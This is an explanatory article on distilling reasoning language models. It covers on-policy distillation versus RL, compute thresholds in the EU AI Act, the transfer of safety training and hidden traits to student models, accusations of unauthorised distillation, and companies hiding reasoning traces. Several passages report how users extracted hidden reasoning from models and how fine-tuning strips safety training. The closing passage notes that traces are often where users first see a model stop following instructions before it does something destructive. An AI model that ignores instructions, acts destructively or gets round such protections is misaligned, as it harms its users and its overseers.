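Yang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team used on-policy distillation for the smaller Qwen3 models, with Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B as teachers. To compare this method directly with RL, they took an 8B student that had already gone through off-policy distillation and trained it further with each method, using only mathematics and programming questions. Figures in brackets give the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

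| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0 (90.0) | 42.8 (83.3) | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| Then RL | 67.6 (90.0) | 55.5 (83.3) | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 (93.3) | 65.5 (86.7) | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher than RL on every test and used a tenth of the GPU hours. Unlike DeepSeek's comparison, this one started RL from a model that had already been distilled. It still leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which gained much of its skill through RL. The 235B model, for example, rose from 70.1% to 85.1% on AIME 2024 during its RL stage.

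Thinking Machines repeated the distillation part in October 2025. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 questions with answers from QwQ-32B, raising its AIME 2024 score to 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. Extrapolating from a trend line, they estimated that reaching 70% through more off-policy distillation would have required two million questions and nine times as much additional compute, or 30 times as much if the teacher first had to write the answers. They quoted the Qwen result for RL instead of running their own.

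A second experiment by Thinking Machines tested detailed scoring without a bigger teacher. The company trained Qwen3-8B-Base by RL for 70 steps, then used the resulting model to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher's AIME score in fewer than ten steps, with 50 to 100 times less compute. Because teacher and student were the same size, the saving came from the scoring and not from a larger model's knowledge. Thinking Machines' explanation is that RL uses most of its compute to search for a strategy that works. Teaching that strategy to another model takes little compute, but the search still has to be done first.

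### New abilities or steadier ones

The bracketed figures in the Qwen comparison bear on a dispute about what RL teaches. If a model has a chance $c$ of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - c)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, averaged over all problems. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged at a large $k$, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. If pass@k rises too, the model can probably solve problems it could not solve before. Yue and colleagues (2025) are among those who argue that RL mainly makes models more reliable.

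The Qwen results fit that view, since RL did not change pass@64 and on-policy distillation raised it. But the rise was only one extra problem on each test. Hochlehnert and colleagues offer somewhat stronger evidence. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR led the 1.5B student by 9.0 points at one attempt and by 0.2 at ten, while the lead of s1.1-7B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on traces from R1, over its starting model grew from 5.7 points to 13.5. On AIME 2025, however, DeepScaleR had a smaller lead at one attempt and kept about half of it at ten.

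Chen and colleagues dispute the claim using programming problems, whose answers a model can hardly guess. Their 7B model stayed about ten points ahead of the R1 student on LiveCodeBench from one attempt to 1,024. It solved 23 problems on one version of the test, and 30 on another, that the student had failed in all 64 attempts. The programming result deserves more weight than one from a test on which the starting model already reaches 90% in 64 attempts, because such a test leaves RL little to add. RL can extend what a small model can solve, at least after distillation and with long training on hard problems. Distillation does so more easily, because the teacher can supply a solution that the student would almost never have found.

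### When a stronger teacher does not help

How much a student model can learn from a teacher depends partly on the student's size. The small Qwen3 models allow a useful comparison because they all went through the same two phases of distillation. On AIME 2024 the 14B model scored 79.3%, the 8B 76.0% and the 4B 73.8%, compared with 81.4% for Qwen3-32B. Scores fell sharply below 4B, to 48.3% at 1.7B and 10.7% at 0.6B. On GPQA Diamond the 0.6B model scored 27.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Still, the 4B model slightly outscored DeepSeek's 32B student from a few months earlier on AIME 2024, helped by a newer base model as well as by the different method.

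The choice of teacher also matters, and a higher-scoring teacher may help little. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used R1's distilled 1.5B model as the student and its distilled 7B model as the teacher. The 7B model scores far higher, but the student improved little. When they replaced the teacher with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, the same 7B model after additional RL, the gains were much larger. DeepSeek had trained both distilled models on the same 800,000 samples, and Li and colleagues conclude that the 7B model had only fitted that data more closely and had nothing new to transfer.

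The researchers tested this by reversing the process. They started with JustRL-1.5B, a version of the 1.5B student that had improved through RL. Distilling it from the model as it was before RL erased the improvement, as expected. Distilling it from the 7B sibling, which scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, lowered its score to the same level. Distillation trains the student to copy how the teacher reasons and does not use the teacher's test score.

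Distillation can also fail when the teacher reasons too differently from the student. Li and colleagues compared two 4B teachers of roughly equal ability for a 1.7B base model. One was a version of Qwen3 that answers without a long trace, and the other was a base model trained directly with RL. The RL-trained teacher gave better results. They measured compatibility as the share of the student's most probable next tokens that were also among the teacher's. This overlap rose from 72% to 91% in successful runs but stagnated in failed ones. Fine-tuning the student on some of the teacher's texts beforehand allowed runs to succeed that would otherwise have failed, which supports the usual practice of starting with off-policy distillation.

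Long traces remain a weak point. Li and colleagues found that the teacher's scores become less reliable later in an attempt, where the text has drifted further from what the teacher would write. Scoring every token is less of an advantage when many of the later scores are unreliable.

### Combining the two methods

By 2026 developers were treating RL and distillation as stages of one process. Alibaba reused the two-phase recipe for small models that handle images, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), and Li and colleagues list MiMo and GLM-5 as other models trained with on-policy distillation. Developers also use distillation to combine the skills of models trained for separate fields in a single general model. Thinking Machines cite DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp as an example of this method, called specialist distillation.

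Their own experiment shows why merging by ordinary fine-tuning is difficult. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and chat. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the document score to 41%.

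Distillation can also run from a smaller model to a larger one. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method that runs the compute-heavy RL on a 4B model and uses the result to train a stronger one. The method combines an 8B model with two versions of the 4B model, one from before RL and one from after, to serve as the teacher. Using three models instead of one lengthened each training step by only 20%, from 868 to 1,043 seconds on two GPUs, because most of the time is spent generating the student's text.

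## How the method spread and why companies closed their reasoning traces

With R1, DeepSeek removed most of the barriers that had kept outsiders from distilling a strong reasoning model. R1 displayed its full reasoning traces, and anyone could download its parameters. DeepSeek released the code and models under the MIT License, which permits almost any use, and told its API customers that they could train other models on the outputs. At its price of $2.19 per million output tokens, a buyer could generate 4.3 billion tokens, as many as DeepSeek had used to train its own distilled models, for about $9,400, not counting wrong answers the buyer would have to discard.

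Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, said the most surprising part of R1 was that about 800,000 samples of good reasoning could turn other models into reasoning models. He expected people to generate such samples with R1 and use them to convert any model they liked. Willison (2025) quoted him eight days after R1's release.

### Open copies and small sets of traces

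DeepSeek had published neither the 800,000 samples nor its training code. Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing open models, started a project called Open-R1 within days to recreate them. The project had R1 solve mathematics problems and published about 220,000 of them along with R1's traces. A 7B model that Open-R1 later trained on a broader set of R1's traces roughly matched DeepSeek's 7B student.

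About a week after the release, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, counted more than 500 models derived from R1, with 2.5 million downloads in total. The count includes compressed and reformatted copies as well as newly trained models, so it is a better measure of interest in R1 than of new distillation.

Other researchers tested how few traces were enough. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 1,000 traces, choosing the questions for difficulty, diversity and quality. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs, and the model scored 50% on AIME 2024. The researchers raised the score to 57% by adding the word "Wait" to the model's trace whenever it was about to stop reasoning, which often led it to correct a mistake. The training traces came from Google's Gemini, but according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the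 group replaced them with R1's in the next version, s1.1.

A thousand solutions are too few to teach a model competition mathematics from scratch, so *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the ability to reason is already latent in the pre-trained model and that the traces mainly bring it out. Gudibande and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about fine-tuning in 2023. Muennighoff and colleagues also trained on their whole pool of 59,000 traces, which raised the AIME score by only one problem.

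But training on 1,000 traces did not bring out all of a model's reasoning ability. DeepSeek's 32B student, from the same Qwen2.5 family, reached 72.6% with 800 times as many samples and a different teacher. The OpenThoughts project also found that more data helped. After more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose questions, answers and teachers, its researchers trained a 7B model on 1.2 million traces. The model scored 53% on AIME 2025, about 15 points above DeepSeek's 7B student. The best teacher they found was QwQ-32B, although R1 itself scored higher on the project's target tests.

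### Rules based on training compute

Distillation on this scale uses far less compute than the thresholds in the European Union's AI Act. Under the European Commission's guidelines, as summarised in the law firm BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025), a model that generates language counts as a general-purpose model if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations. Above $10^{25}$, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. Fine-tuning the 32B student took roughly $2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, a fiftieth of the lower threshold and a five-thousandth of the higher one.

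Under a separate rule, developers who modify someone else's model take on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion tokens, which by the usual approximation comes to $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations for the 32B model. A third of that is about 600 times the compute used to train the student. Including the compute for writing the traces barely changes the comparison, since 4.3 billion tokens at two operations for each of R1's 37 billion active parameters add only $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations.

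The Commission set this threshold high to spare the many small firms that adapt existing models. Alibaba also keeps its obligations for the original Qwen model. But a rule of this kind counts the compute used in the last step, while most of the compute behind the student's new ability went into training the teacher. Even the teacher would fall below the higher threshold, because training R1's base model took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

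### What else passes to the student

DeepSeek did much of R1's safety training after collecting the samples used to train the students. In the second RL stage, it rewarded harmless replies, using a scoring model trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. The six students had no such stage. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo and colleagues rate R1's safety as moderate, about equal to GPT-4o's, and warn that further fine-tuning can undo the protections of any public model.

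DeepSeek's own fine-tuning apparently had this effect on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the R1 student built on it was less safe than the original. They also found more dangerous material in the reasoning traces than in the final answers. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns more generally that a student can copy a teacher's skills, such as programming, but acquire little of its safety training.

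A student model can also pick up traits that aren't visible in its training text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model, or nearly the same one. R1 and its students have different base models, which should prevent this kind of transfer. The students could still pick up traits from the visible content of their training text, because about 178,000 of the 800,000 samples were on general subjects, some of them about the model's own identity.

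American companies that build on Chinese models worry that Chinese political censorship may pass to student models in this way. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla tested this for the American company CTGT in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (2026). They used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 2026 model, to teach financial reasoning to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They then asked both models matched pairs of questions, such as one about the famine of China's Great Leap Forward and one about the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four American models graded the answers for censorship on a scale of 0 to 100.

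On 76 pairs of political questions, the teacher's answers about China scored 45 points higher for censorship than its answers to the matched questions. The difference was −1.4 points for the student and +0.4 for GPT-OSS-120B before training. The censorship did not transfer, but two conditions made transfer less likely. The teacher and student had different base models, and the training text dealt with finance, so it gave the student few examples of political evasion to copy. CTGT also has a commercial interest in the result, since it promotes its own finance models in the same article.

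### Accusations of unauthorised distillation

DeepSeek permits anyone to train on R1's outputs, but American companies and officials accuse it of training on American models without permission, which they call adversarial distillation. The accusation dates to January 2025, when R1 became famous. Wildeford recalls in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News that month of "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

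Guo and colleagues write that V3-Base learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books. They acknowledge that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have absorbed some of their knowledge indirectly, but DeepSeek denies adding such text on purpose. This account covers only pre-training. It does not establish where all of V3's later fine-tuning data came from, and DeepSeek reused some of that data for R1 and the distilled models. R1-Zero, however, improved through RL on its own attempts, which required no other company's traces.

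Anthropic has published the largest figures, reporting that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. CNAS argues that even a third of this would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude".

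By these numbers, a third is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 12 to 31 times the 4.3 billion that DeepSeek used. Anthropic attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot, but only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's share is 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than it generated with its own models for R1. The figures are much stronger evidence against MiniMax and Moonshot than against DeepSeek. They count only what the companies requested and don't measure how much of it they used for training.

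In April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. A House committee unanimously approved a bill, H.R. 8283, to identify and punish those responsible. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also alleged that DeepSeek had targeted the reasoning of American models to train both V3 and R1.

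China's foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). Its commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). The charge of a double standard has some basis, because CNAS's definition of adversarial distillation covers only work for a foreign adversary. An American start-up that broke the same terms of use would fall outside it.

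At the end of September, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had stopped an attempt to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by late July. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but offered no technical evidence for this and declined to give more details "for security reasons".

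### How much the copying matters

DeepSeek's student models trained on text alone, yet on AIME the 32B model nearly matched the checkpoint that had written its reasoning samples. This partly answers sceptics who argue that outsiders gain little from distillation because closed models do not reveal their probabilities. Text is still a noisier signal, and on-policy distillation normally needs the probabilities. Unlike outsiders using a closed model, DeepSeek also had complete traces and could generate as many as it wanted. The students were much smaller than their teacher, so their success does not show that a laboratory could build a leading model from a rival's outputs.

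Others say that Chinese laboratories no longer depend on American models. These laboratories have strong teacher models of their own, and Alibaba used two of them to train the smaller Qwen3 models. A stronger teacher is also not always necessary. In CTGT's experiment, a model trained on its own corrected answers did as well in finance as the one distilled from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

CNAS replies that firms in a fiercely competitive market would not run such large campaigns if they gained nothing. It also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". Besides providing traces, a stronger model can clean training data or grade a student model's attempts during RL. These are good reasons to think that the outputs are worth having, but they do not show how far Chinese models would fall behind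 without them.

CNAS concedes that nobody has measured this. A direct test would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, and would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark scores are no substitute because they can be explained in more than one way. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles, which could result from distillation or from developers putting more effort into commercially useful skills.

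### Exact traces against summaries

OpenAI had hidden its models' reasoning traces since o1, showing users summaries instead. In November 2026, its *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported an experiment on how well this protects against distillation. The teacher was a model of the Astra class, the company's most capable line, working on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on the summaries and another on the exact traces, then gave both a short round of RL.

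*OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the scores on two cybersecurity tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers. The scores are percentages, and the token figures are limits on how much the student could write.

| Test | Stage and token limit | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
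| ExploitBench | Before RL, 520,000 | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After RL, 520,000 | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| ExploitBench | After RL, 16,000 | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before RL, 520,000 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After RL, 520,000 | 30.6 | 38.4 |

When allowed to reason at length, the version of the student model trained on exact traces outscored the version trained only on summaries on both tests. When limited to shorter reasoning, it did worse on ExploitBench, perhaps because it had learned to write long traces and ran out of tokens. OpenAI concluded that protecting the traces limits how much ability a copier can transfer. The results support this, but the version trained on summaries still reached about three-quarters of the other's score on ExploitBench and four-fifths on SEC-bench Pro, so hiding the traces slows copying but does not prevent it. The experiment covers only one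 student model, though OpenAI is testing others. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to hide its traces.

OpenAI has strengthened its protections in response. In its own tests, attempts to obtain the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra as first released in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). Its new usage policy bars customers from using its models to write, select or grade training data for a competing model. These terms are almost the opposite of those under which DeepSeek released R1.

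Anthropic announced similar measures in October and reported that these had cut the reasoning outsiders obtained to between a tenth and less than a hundredth of the earlier level. Academic researchers have proposed altering a teacher model's traces to deter copying, rather than hiding them altogether. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) studied ways to do this in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*.

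The restrictions also cause problems for legitimate customers. With OpenAI's newest models, a program that edits or shortens the earlier part of a conversation can lose the reasoning that followed it. The model then has to reason again, which takes longer, costs more and can make the answer worse. Anthropic says it mistakenly blocks less than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but it charges for blocked requests, as 日本時事新聞 reported. OpenAI gave no such figure.

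Customers also lose a way to check the model's work. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need them when a model acts on its own for long periods. He accepts that a trace is not a fully reliable account of what the model is doing, but it is often where a user first sees that the model has stopped following instructions. Without it, the user may find out only after the model has done something destructive. People who run R1 or its distilled models on their own machines can still read the full traces.
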